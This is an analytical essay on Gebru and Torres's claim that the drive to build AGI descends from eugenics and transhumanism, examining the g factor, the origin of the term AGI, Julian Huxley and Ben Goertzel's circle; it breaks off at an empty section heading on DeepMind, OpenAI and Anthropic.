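# Does the idea of artificial general intelligence descend from eugenics and transhumanism? The claim by Gebru and Torres

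## What Gebru and Torres claim

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They trace the connection through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits, and through several newer movements whose members founded, funded or inspired the leading AI companies.

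AGI means AI that can do roughly the whole range of cognitive tasks that people can, though definitions differ. Gebru and Torres published their argument as *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Gebru had already been giving talks about it for more than a year.

Gebru is a computer scientist known for research on racial and gender bias in facial recognition. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023) reported that she lost that position after refusing to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, but Google says she resigned. In 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

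Torres is a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, and used to belong to one of the movements the paper attacks. At Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public discussion with Gebru in 2023, Torres described years spent among longtermists and gave three reasons for leaving: reading scholars who were not white men, finding the philosophical case for longtermism weaker than expected, and concluding that longtermism, like past utopian movements that turned violent, combined a promise of paradise with a willingness to let the ends justify the means.

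Eugenics was a programme to improve human populations by influencing heredity. The English scientist Francis Galton named it in 1883. Its followers wanted people with traits they admired to have more children ("positive" eugenics) and people they judged unfit to have fewer or none ("negative" eugenics). Governments in the United States, Germany and elsewhere forcibly sterilised people for eugenic reasons.

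Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) writes that the first wave declined in the 1970s and a second emerged in the 1990s, after genetic engineering and biotechnology had made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. At the Truthdig event, Torres distinguished the two waves by their methods. First-wave eugenicists tried to change who reproduced, so they had to wait many generations for results. Second-wave eugenicists hope to alter people directly, with genetic engineering, nanotechnology or AI.

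### The seven ideologies

Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL while the two were drafting the paper, because they kept having to stop and list affiliations. The example Torres gave was Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Bostrom is a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement of the 1990s, expects a technological singularity, worked closely with the leading modern cosmist, has ties to the Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Torres went through the seven names in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an article of June 2023:

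- Transhumanism is the wish to re-engineer human beings into "posthumans" with much longer lives and greater abilities.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, active from the late 1980s.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that technological change, perhaps through an AI that keeps improving itself, will outrun human comprehension and open the way to utopia.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, is the hope that people will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
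- Rationalism means the community around the website LessWrong, which the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and whose members try to improve their own reasoning. It has little to do with the older philosophical school of that name.
- Effective altruism is the attempt to do the most good possible with limited resources, using evidence and calculation.
- Longtermism is the view that influencing the far future matters most, because most people who will ever live may live then.

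Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of this bundle and treats Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on it. The other three movements developed in sequence. Transhumanists started the Rationalist community, some of its members turned to ethics and effective altruism, and longtermism came out of effective altruism. Gebru acknowledged at the Truthdig event that these three later movements do not have to be transhumanist. She saw in all seven the utilitarian aim of maximising some quantity of value. But that aim has an origin other than eugenics, since Jeremy Bentham was writing utilitarian philosophy nearly a century before Galton coined the word "eugenics".

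Torres also defines membership loosely. Early in the June 2023 article, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later as anyone with links to more than one of its ideologies. The second definition includes far more people, and a link to a movement is poor evidence of what someone wants.

### The argument

Put as steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists, among them the biologist Julian Huxley, developed transhumanism.
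2. The other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism or share its members.
3. People in these communities founded, funded or inspired the companies now racing to build AGI.
4. The values behind the race therefore have their roots in eugenics.

The conclusion about values does not follow from the history alone, because a movement can drop what its founders believed. So Gebru and Torres also claim that the racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism of the old eugenicists remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. Second-wave eugenicists deny that they share those attitudes. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres find the denial dubious.

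Much also depends on how broadly one defines "eugenics". Torres said at the Truthdig event that transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a version of it. This version is usually called "liberal eugenics", in which individuals choose improvements for themselves or their children and no state imposes them. Torres doubts that it would stay liberal in practice. Under this broad definition, a transhumanist who wants AGI is a eugenicist today, regardless of the history. A reader who reserves the word for control over who reproduces will accept only that some of the people who first developed transhumanism were eugenicists.

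Gebru and Torres drew on primary texts by leading figures in the push for AGI, investigative reporting on projects and on the money connecting organisations, and secondary histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources are good evidence of who wrote what and who paid whom, but weaker evidence that an attitude is "widespread", since a movement's leading figures are not a representative sample of its members.

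They use this evidence to argue that the seven ideologies share four properties. The first is that all have ties to transhumanism and their communities overlap today, with people such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk belonging to several. The second is discriminatory attitudes, for which Gebru and Torres quote prominent members and point to those members' support for Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on IQ, class and race. The third is influence. By their count, a group of current and former billionaires that includes Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz has put tens of billions of dollars into these ideologies.

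The remaining property is an eschatology, a doctrine about the final fate of humanity, in which AGI will bring paradise if its makers get it right and extinction if they get it wrong. Gebru told her audience at Stanford in February 2023 that AGI and eugenics share this talk of utopia and apocalypse. The resemblance is weak evidence of descent because the pattern is so common. Torres's own article likens transhumanism, with its promise of eternal life and its version of resurrection, to Christianity.

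Gebru and Torres also limit their claim in ways that both critics and admirers tend to overlook. They write in the paper's abstract that values with eugenic roots motivate "much" of the pursuit of AGI, which leaves room for other motives. They concede that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews", and that people working on AGI may not notice how close they are to these worldviews. Torres wrote in 2023 that the profit motive of course drives Microsoft and Google, but that the bundle is an equally integral part of the picture.

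Gebru conceded a further point when an audience member asked about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's leading systems. She answered that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had worked on deep learning for decades without belonging to the bundle, and that the two groups merged later through companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. So even on her account, the bundle contributed the goal, while the main technique came from elsewhere.

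Gebru and Torres end the paper by advising researchers to give up on AGI and build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. They argue from engineering. A program that translates between two named languages has a specification that its makers can test it against. Nobody can draw up appropriate tests for a system that is supposed to do anything for anyone, so nobody can show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres add that trying to build such systems uses up scarce resources, exploits workers, and lets companies that describe themselves as guardians of humanity's future escape blame for harm they do now.

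Gebru and Torres connect their claim that general systems are impossible to test to the history by arguing that the wish for a machine-god led companies to build systems without a defined purpose. But that claim is equally strong or weak whether or not the idea of AGI can be traced back to Galton's eugenics.

### Transhumanism and IQ in the authors' own words

People who repeat the claim often conflate two lines of descent from eugenics to AGI. One runs through transhumanism. The other runs through intelligence testing, particularly the g factor, the psychologist Charles Spearman's statistical factor for what different mental tests have in common across a group of people. Gebru and Torres rely far more on the line through transhumanism.

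Gebru said at the Truthdig event that she had long heard eugenicist undertones in AI. Other writers had traced some of them to John McCarthy and the people who coined the term "artificial intelligence". She expected the connection to AGI to be similarly indirect. Then, for the paper, she read the 2007 book on AGI by Ben Goertzel and a collaborator, and then Goertzel's cosmist manifesto. "Wow, okay, so this link is direct," she recalled thinking, because Goertzel wanted AGI in order to create posthumans.

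Gebru's evidence directly connects an early champion of AGI with transhumanism. To connect AGI with eugenics, she also needs the history of how transhumanism began. Torres agreed with her that the connection was direct, but described it as running "via transhumanism".

Gebru makes the same argument in her talks. At Stanford she said that AGI "has roots in first wave eugenics" and argued that transhumanism is inherently discriminatory, because anyone who defines an enhanced human also ranks the rest. She spoke to Middlebury College by video on 24 April 2023, and three students in the audience published notes, all titled *Learning from Timnit Gebru*. According to Macalintal (2023), Gebru compared several definitions of AGI to show that the term is not well defined, then linked AGI to eugenics through a shared desire to radically modify the human organism. Canonigo (2023) noted that she traced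 all seven ideologies back to first-wave eugenics. Gallop (2023) agreed with her overall but had hoped she would explain more clearly how twentieth-century eugenics and AI connect.

The abstract of a later talk, in UC Davis School of Law's *#TeamHuman*, emphasizes the people who "christened" AGI and their goal of a superior race, "transhuman AGI". *TESCREAL*, a still later reference entry by Torres, traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as to eugenics.

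IQ plays a smaller part in their argument. Gebru and Torres discuss it under discriminatory attitudes, as a preoccupation of people in these communities, and write that the "obsession with IQ can be traced back to first-wave eugenicists". One of their examples, according to Globaia's guide to the paper, is a scoring system for people that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested and that took IQ into account. Gebru set the subject aside in her recorded talk for SaTML, a machine-learning conference. In *Robots are Racist*, a hostile column about that recording, Solana quotes her as saying she was "not going to talk about the history of IQ tests here" and adding that the tests were themselves quite racist. The newspaper's report from Stanford and the three sets of notes from Middlebury don't mention Spearman or g, and Gebru and Torres explained the connection to eugenics at the Truthdig event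 without mentioning either.

Intelligence is an important part of their argument. *What Is TESCREALism?*, Morris's sympathetic essay about the paper, picks out the eugenicists' attempts to define "intelligence" as a particular root of the bundle. But tracing a community's fixation on IQ to eugenicists is different from deriving the concept of general machine intelligence from Spearman's statistics, and none of these accounts attributes that derivation to Gebru and Torres. Other works argue separately for a link between intelligence testing and AI. *The Problem with Intelligence*, for example, sets out five ways the history of the word "intelligence" in colonialism and scientific racism may be affecting debates about AI.

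### Name, idea and motive

The claim that AGI "has roots in" eugenics can mean at least three things. Eugenics might be the source of the term "artificial general intelligence", of the concept of a machine with general intelligence, or of people's reasons for wanting to build one.

The paper's thesis is about motive. Its abstract concerns the "normative framework" behind the goal, and Gebru's institute, DAIR, introduces the paper on its *The TESCREAL Bundle* page with the question "What motivates the drive to attempt to build it?" Gebru's discovery about Goertzel is relevant to both the name and one man's motive, since Goertzel promoted the term and wrote down what he wanted from the technology. It is less relevant to the idea itself. Solana's column is abusive, but he makes a fair point that although the name may be new, machines of general intelligence were part of the story of AI from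 the beginning, and one had appeared in film by 1968 as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The concept of AGI, its name and the motives for building it could each have come from a different place. Even if the concept of general machine intelligence owes something to Spearman, an engineer could adopt it without caring about heredity. Goertzel's circle may have supplied the name, but that would not show that the founders of OpenAI or DeepMind wanted AGI for Goertzel's reasons.

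## Evidence from the name and the definitions: the link to IQ research

People who helped choose the term "artificial general intelligence" say that they took "general intelligence" from psychology. Psychologists use the phrase for g, the factor they estimate with IQ tests, and several of the psychologists who developed those tests were eugenicists. This seems to be a more direct link between eugenics and AGI than the one through transhumanism. How much it explains depends on whether AI researchers adopted only the phrase or also the theory behind it.

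### What g is

The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together perfectly. In 1904 Spearman proposed that one common factor accounts for all these correlations. A test's "loading" is its correlation with that factor. If two tests are related only through this factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

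Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a puzzle test 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. A psychologist sees only these three correlations and has to work out the loadings from them. Multiplying the two correlations that involve vocabulary and dividing by the third cancels the other tests' loadings and leaves the square of the vocabulary loading. The vocabulary loading is therefore √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = √0.64 = 0.8.

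Calculating g requires scores from many people who differ from one another. One person's scores have no correlation, and if everyone in a group scored the same, there would be no g to find, however clever they were. Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, therefore describe g in this statistical sense as a property of a population. They say it accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in test scores.

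Spearman also made the much stronger claim that g is a kind of mental energy, but many neuroscientists doubt that the brain has any such single general mechanism. Serpico and Frixione cite a rival explanation by Han van der Maas and colleagues, in which separate abilities help one another develop during childhood and so become correlated without a common cause. The correlations also don't show whether people differ because of their genes, their schooling or their health, so someone can accept g as a statistical pattern without accepting any claim about heredity.

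### The eugenic history of intelligence testing

Many of the people who worked on g believed that intelligence was largely hereditary, and drew eugenic conclusions. Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that talent runs in families, and in the 1880s he tested the reaction time, hearing and other traits of visitors to his London laboratory. In 1888 he introduced correlation, the statistic on which Spearman's 1904 paper depends. In 1912 Spearman and Bernard Hart imagined a future in which people would need a minimum score to vote and to have children.

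The French psychologist Alfred Binet published his test in 1905 for a different purpose, to identify schoolchildren who needed extra help, and he objected to treating intelligence as a fixed quantity. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a survey and definition of intelligence for AI researchers, describes the test as 30 short tasks related to everyday problems, such as counting coins and naming parts of the body.

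American eugenicists then took up the test. Henry Goddard, who ran research at a New Jersey institution for people then called "feeble-minded", translated it in 1908. In *The Kallikak Family* (1912) he traced feeble-mindedness through one family's descendants and urged that such people be kept from having children. Lewis Terman of Stanford University published his revision, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916 and hoped testing would help limit reproduction among the feeble-minded. His test became a basis for the tests the US Army used to classify recruits in the First World War.

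Binet's example shows that intelligence testing did not begin as a eugenic project, and that teachers and eugenicists could use the same tasks. It is weaker evidence against a link between eugenics and g, Spearman's general factor, because Binet's test did not depend on g and Spearman himself held eugenic views.

### How AGI got its name

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Ben Goertzel knows of is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland. Gubrud warned that "assembler-based nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence" would change warfare far more than the Pentagon expected. He feared that rival powers able to fully automate military production would feel pressure to build up their forces and strike first.

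The AI field got the phrase separately. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with abilities as broad as a person's, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a 2011 blog post, that he thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence".

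The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for something similar. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked the term because it implied that existing systems were "weak", and because philosophers used it for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

Springer's edition of the book is dated 2007, although Goertzel remembers it as 2005. Legg had suggested the term around 2002, and Gubrud had used it about five years before that, so Goertzel did not coin it in 2007. This does little to weaken Gebru and Torres's argument, which requires only that the field took its name from Goertzel's circle.

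Goertzel's testimony is good evidence that this circle had IQ research in mind. In the 2011 post, he counted the connection with g among the name's strengths. He said more in a 2020 interview on Lex Fridman's podcast, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*. By then he was no longer sure whether Legg or Peter Voss, another AI entrepreneur on the email list, had proposed the phrase. But he remembered that both men reasoned partly from psychology, where researchers already spoke of general intelligence and called it g, so a machine version would be artificial general intelligence.

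Pei Wang, who was also in the discussion, writes in his online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007; last updated February 2026) that g inspired the concept of AGI as well.

These accounts are from memory, and Goertzel's two differ about who thought of the phrase. But they agree about the connection to g, which he first mentioned long before critics began to use it against the field. None of the accounts mentions heredity or breeding. Goertzel also thinks the phrase was obvious in hindsight, and jokes that some Russian will turn out to have published it in 1953.

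Wang's statement about the concept is harder to accept as it stands, because a few lines later he writes that to many AGI researchers "AGI" is the original "AI", with a letter added to distinguish it from work on specific problems. Both remarks can be true if these researchers borrowed a label from g, and perhaps a way of thinking about breadth, for an aim that AI research already had.

### Whether the theory came with the name

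Legg is the best person to test this on, because he suggested the name and then, with Marcus Hutter, published a formal definition of machine intelligence. The two had read a lot of psychometrics and were sympathetic to it. They call standard intelligence tests some of the most statistically reliable tests in psychology. They explain g at some length and quote Arthur Jensen, a psychologist notorious for arguing that genes probably account for part of the gap in average IQ between Black and white Americans.

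Legg and Hutter based their own definition on ten by psychologists, including one by Binet and one by David Wechsler, whose IQ tests are still in use. They looked for features the definitions shared and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

But they rejected IQ as a way of measuring it. An IQ score always places a person relative to some larger group. Some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the whole distribution would shift every time the technology improved. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure instead, and arrived at this one:

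Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, which may be a program, an animal or a person. Each environment μ is a task or game that a computer could in principle run, and that sends the agent observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, with a maximum of 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more, but an agent has to do well in a great many environments to score highly.

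In a toy case with only two environments, of 2 and 3 bits, an agent that expects a reward of 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.4 in the other scores 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.25. The calculation doesn't involve any other agent, so the score would be the same if the agent were alone or among a billion people. By contrast, g can be calculated only from a group of people whose test scores differ.

The mathematics also has a separate origin. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, trace it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s and to AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent. They call the measure "non-anthropocentric" but admit it is hard to turn into a practical test, because no computer can calculate its exact value.

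The formula does use one idea from IQ testing. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They cite IQ tests to show that this is intelligent behaviour. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, even though a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their emphasis on decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter therefore took from the tests a disputed view of what counts as a good answer, but not the ranking of people, which is what eugenicists wanted the tests for.

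According to Serpico and Frixione, Goertzel and Wang also quickly dismissed any connection between AGI research and g in 2007, because AI projects are concerned with the psychological description of human intelligence only in a weak sense.

Serpico and Frixione think this was premature. Their answer depends on what researchers are trying to copy. Those who want a machine to behave as intelligently as a person can ignore how the brain works, and might use IQ tests as one check among several. Those who want to reproduce the brain's mechanisms need to know whether the brain has a general mechanism. If they assume it does, they take on all the weaknesses of that theory. Serpico and Frixione see a similar intuition in Wang's own proposal for a single flexible mechanism that would run many specialised programs.

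Even so, they conclude that psychometric ideas of intelligence do not play a central part in AI, and that most designs treat intelligence as the product of many processes. This conclusion is useful evidence because it comes from critics who thought AGI researchers should pay more attention to g. They would have had less reason to write if those researchers had adopted the theory of g along with the name.

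### Where psychometrics came back

AI researchers have since gone back to psychology for definitions, and in two cases the resulting link to IQ research is much closer than the link through the name.

In spring 2023 a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about OpenAI's model GPT-4. An early version took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 Wall Street Journal editorial signed by 52 academics, who called intelligence "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. That April the web developer Baldur Bjarnason published a one-sentence note, *Linda Gottfredson*, which identified her as the writer of the definition and linked to a profile of her by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremist groups.

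Gottfredson, a psychologist at the University of Delaware, wrote the editorial during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. The editorial also discussed differences in average IQ between racial groups. She had received grants from the Pioneer Fund, a foundation that American eugenicists set up in 1937.

The Microsoft team later removed the citation. In *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, an extract from their book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna (2025) report that the revised paper gives only a preliminary definition, which doesn't refer to psychology. Hanna is research director at DAIR, Gebru's institute. She and Bender argue that trying to identify general intelligence is "inherently racist and ableist to its core", and that this makes pursuing AGI foolhardy at best.

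The episode does not support such a strong conclusion. The borrowed sentence lists abilities and does not mention genes or groups, and the team still claimed to see sparks of AGI after removing the sentence. The citation does show how readily AI researchers turn to this literature without asking where it came from. Legg and Hutter had quoted the same sentence in 2007 as "a fairly mainstream perspective", though they preferred their own definition because it was more abstract.

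The other case has a stronger link to IQ research because it borrows a whole theory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make that measurable, it uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis, the family of methods that Spearman began. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the theory with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

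Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory's middle level, adapted human tests for each, and made each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The co-authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, and Yoshua Bengio, whom Gebru had placed outside the TESCREAL bundle.

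Here IQ research supplied much of the content of a definition of AGI. The score still differs from g because psychologists derive the loadings on g from how scores vary together across people, while Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Reynolds (2025) objects to that choice in *From Checklists to Clusters*. A system with 90 percent for speed and zero for long-term memory storage would still get nine points for speed, although it could not retain anything new.

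*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper of June 2026, treats it as an open question whether the adapted tests measure the same property in a machine as in a person. It also separates the theory, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from the later decisions about adapting and weighting the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues imported the theory to settle arguments about what "AGI" means, more than twenty years after Legg suggested the name, so their borrowing can't explain why anyone wanted AGI in the first place.

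### A single scale of intelligence

Legg's more recent definitions are closer to everyday usage than his formula was. In 2025 he and three colleagues at Google DeepMind described AGI as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". He similarly defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Both definitions use human ability as a threshold for machines, a comparison he and Hutter had avoided, but neither requires anyone to rank people by ability.

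A deeper resemblance to IQ may be the assumption that intelligence forms a single scale, on which AI climbs from "narrow" to human level and beyond. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no such scale exists. Building one would require listing every type of task, weighting each and combining the results, and other equally reasonable choices would rank the same systems differently. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests without having the general abilities that such scores may indicate in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that the correlation between test scores and wider ability holds, at best, only in humans.

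Their objection also applies to Legg and Hutter's formula, which doesn't need a population but does turn intelligence into one number. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so a different language changes the weights and can change which of two agents scores higher.

Yet Chilson and Schwitzgebel keep the idea of general intelligence, which they define as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They cite Legg and Hutter for a related definition. They think a system can have more or less general intelligence in many respects that don't add up to an overall total. On that view, a researcher could reject g and the single scale and still try to build a machine that does most of what people can do.

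## Evidence from people and institutions: the link to transhumanism

The phrase "general intelligence" came from IQ research, but that doesn't explain why anyone would want to build a generally intelligent machine. Gebru and Torres argue that the motive passed from British eugenicists through transhumanists such as Ben Goertzel to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Julian Huxley

The British biologist Julian Huxley (1887–1975) was one of the founders of modern evolutionary theory and the first director-general of UNESCO. He was also a committed eugenicist. He joined the Eugenics Society as a fellow in 1925 and was its president from 1959 to 1962 (Dunér, 2025, *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*).

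Huxley wrote the word "transhumanism" in a private note in February 1951 as the name for a future religion. He used it in a public lecture that April and made it the title of a 1957 essay. There he hoped that humanity as a whole would "transcend itself" by realising new possibilities of human nature.

Writers on both sides have got these dates wrong. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) dates the word to 1927, probably because Huxley reissued a book from that year in 1957. Globaia's guide to Gebru and Torres's paper says Huxley developed transhumanism while he was president of the Eugenics Society, but he became president eight years after choosing the word. The correction makes little difference to Gebru and Torres's argument, since Huxley had joined the society long before 1951.

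The word "transhumanism" does not come from eugenics. An English translator of Dante used "transhuman" in 1814 to describe the poet's ascent towards heaven. In 1937 the French engineer Jean Coutrot used "transhumanisme" to mean an ideology that would unite different groups of people. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin used "trans-humaine" at about the same time. Huxley's notes mention T. S. Eliot, who wrote a play in which a character speaks of being "transhumanised" through suffering.

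Scholars disagree about how much eugenics there was in Huxley's transhumanism. Some read it as a hope for social and cultural progress. Dunér, who worked from Huxley's papers, concludes that Huxley also wanted to improve people biologically, perhaps to the point of creating a new species. Huxley believed that natural selection had reached its limits and that humans now had to direct evolution themselves. One of his proposals was artificial insemination with sperm from selected donors. Dunér's evidence strongly supports Gebru and Torres's claim that a leading eugenicist shaped early transhumanism.

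Two other British scientists had published similar ideas in the 1920s. In *Daedalus* (1923), the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane imagined using genetics to make people taller, healthier and smarter, and growing babies in artificial wombs. He still defended eugenics after the Second World War. J. D. Bernal wrote about space colonies and bionic implants in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929).

Bernal's book is closer than Huxley's work to the transhumanism that interests AI researchers. According to Dunér, Huxley never wrote directly about merging people with machines. At a symposium in 1963, when another speaker suggested linking human brains through machines to form a "multiple brain", Huxley replied only that such ideas greatly interested him.

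### The movement's own history

Transhumanists prefer to trace their ideas to sources older than eugenics. Bostrom starts with the Epic of Gilgamesh, in which a king searches for a plant that would save him from death. He continues through Renaissance humanism and the Enlightenment, and concludes that transhumanism "has roots in rational humanism". His best example is the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century philosopher who suggested that the average human lifespan might have no fixed limit.

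Dunér objects that a resemblance between old and new ideas does not prove descent. She argues that Enlightenment thinkers wanted to reorganise society and, before Darwin, could not think of humanity as an unfinished species. Condorcet does not fit her argument well, because he expected medicine to change how long people live. But Bostrom himself says that Darwin made it more plausible to see present-day humans as an early phase of evolution.

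Their histories are compatible if one separates two parts of transhumanism. The wish for a longer life and greater abilities is much older than eugenics, so a transhumanist can share it without having taken anything from Galton. The plan to take control of human evolution came after Darwin, and eugenicists were among its main advocates.

Modern transhumanism took shape in California in the late 1980s, and it is less clear how much Huxley influenced its founders. The philosopher Max More, who led the Extropians, says that he coined "transhumanism" independently and that Huxley's use of it came to light years later. But in 1991, a year after More's founding essay, his magazine *Extropy* printed a list of futuristic words that credited "transhuman" to Huxley and "transhumanism" to More. A revised list two years later left Huxley out.

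Dunér also found indirect ways the word could have reached More. A 1965 book on cyborgs credited Huxley with the concept of the transhuman. The futurist FM-2030 used that book in his teaching and later published *Are You a Transhuman?*, which More reviewed. Another book on More's reading list mentioned "Sir Julian Huxley's 'trans-humans'".

Huxley and More shared more than vocabulary. Both thought that the human species was unfinished, that evolution was speeding up and that people should steer it. Dunér takes this as evidence of continuity, though she adds that similarity alone does not establish influence. She also agrees with another historian that the transhumanist movement would probably have developed in the same way if Huxley had never coined its name.

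Huxley and the Extropians also differed greatly in their politics. In the 1930s Huxley wanted a scientific elite to plan society. More and the other Extropians rejected central planning, favoured free markets and thought that each person should decide what to do with their own body.

### Liberal eugenics

That emphasis on individual choice is the usual defence against the charge of eugenics. *Playing to lose* (Oxford University Press, 2021) describes transhumanists as arguing that the old eugenics was wrong because governments ran it, whereas they would leave every decision to the people concerned. *A not so new eugenics* names Nick Agar, Julian Savulescu, John Harris and Bostrom among the writers who have defended genetic enhancement on these terms. They say the old eugenics was unscientific and pursued a single ideal of perfection, while the new, "liberal" eugenics respects individual rights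 and allows for different ideals.

Torres replied at the Truthdig event that there are "pretty good arguments" that a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice, but did not go through them. A common argument is that if most parents pay to make their children cleverer, the rest must do the same or see their own children fall behind, even though no law compels them. A defender can answer that private schooling creates the same pressure and that few people would ban it for that reason. Competition may make the choice less free, but it is much less coercive than forced sterilisation.

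Another objection is that choice separates the new eugenics from the old less cleanly than its defenders suggest. In 1926 Huxley called it a travesty to associate eugenics with state control and "eugenic policemen". In 1935 the eugenicist Herbert Brewer predicted that parents would feel closer to a child conceived with a selected donor, because the child would embody their ideals. Bostrom speculated in 2003 that some parents might find it easier to love a genetically enhanced child. Dunér compares the Brewer and Bostrom passages as evidence that this hope persisted after the politics changed.

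The liberal defence relies on individual consent, so it also applies poorly to AGI. People can decline a drug, an implant or a genetic treatment, but nobody can opt out of a world that a superintelligent machine has transformed. This is a good objection to the transhumanist project of using AGI to remake humanity, but it does not make the project eugenic. Building a machine changes nobody's heredity, so it counts as eugenics only under Gebru and Torres's broad definition.

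### Goertzel's circle

Among the people who named AGI, the evidence of a link to transhumanism is strongest for Goertzel. Globaia's guide lists him as a transhumanist, a cosmist and a participant in the Extropian movement. He was director of research for a time at the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to work on superintelligent AI. He later chaired Humanity+, the successor to the World Transhumanist Association.

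In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), Goertzel looked forward to people merging with technology and travelling to the stars. He wrote that uploading minds to computers would give "an indefinite lifespan to those who choose to leave biology behind". The book came out about eight years after his circle settled on the name AGI, but his ties to the Extropians were older. Goertzel plainly wanted AGI for transhumanist reasons, but the passages Globaia quotes are about uploaded minds, space and re-engineering the universe, and contain nothing about breeding or ranking people.

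Shane Legg, who probably suggested the name, also had clear ties to these communities. A Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute gave him a prize for his doctoral research on machine superintelligence. In 2011 he told an interviewer from LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In Truthdig, Gebru placed DeepMind's founders, "especially Shane Legg", in the bundle without giving evidence. The prize and the interview support her claim as far as his associations go, but they also suggest that he was at least as worried about AGI as hopeful.

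The case is much weaker for Peter Voss, the other person who may have coined the name, and for Goertzel's co-editor, Cassio Pennachin. Neither Globaia nor Jaiswal discusses them when summarising the paper. At the event, Gebru referred to Pennachin only as Goertzel's "collaborator", without naming him. Voss wrote a chapter for the book, and Pennachin worked with Goertzel on AI software for years. This shows that both were interested in building AGI, but people can work with a transhumanist for different reasons, without being transhumanists themselves.

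Mark Gubrud's case shows how misleading associations can be. Gubrud, who used the phrase before any of them, wrote his 1997 paper for a conference of the Foresight Institute, which the nanotechnology advocate Eric Drexler had co-founded and which Dunér places close to transhumanism. That link alone might suggest that Gubrud was part of the movement, but he wrote the paper as a warning and went on to campaign against autonomous weapons.

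### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

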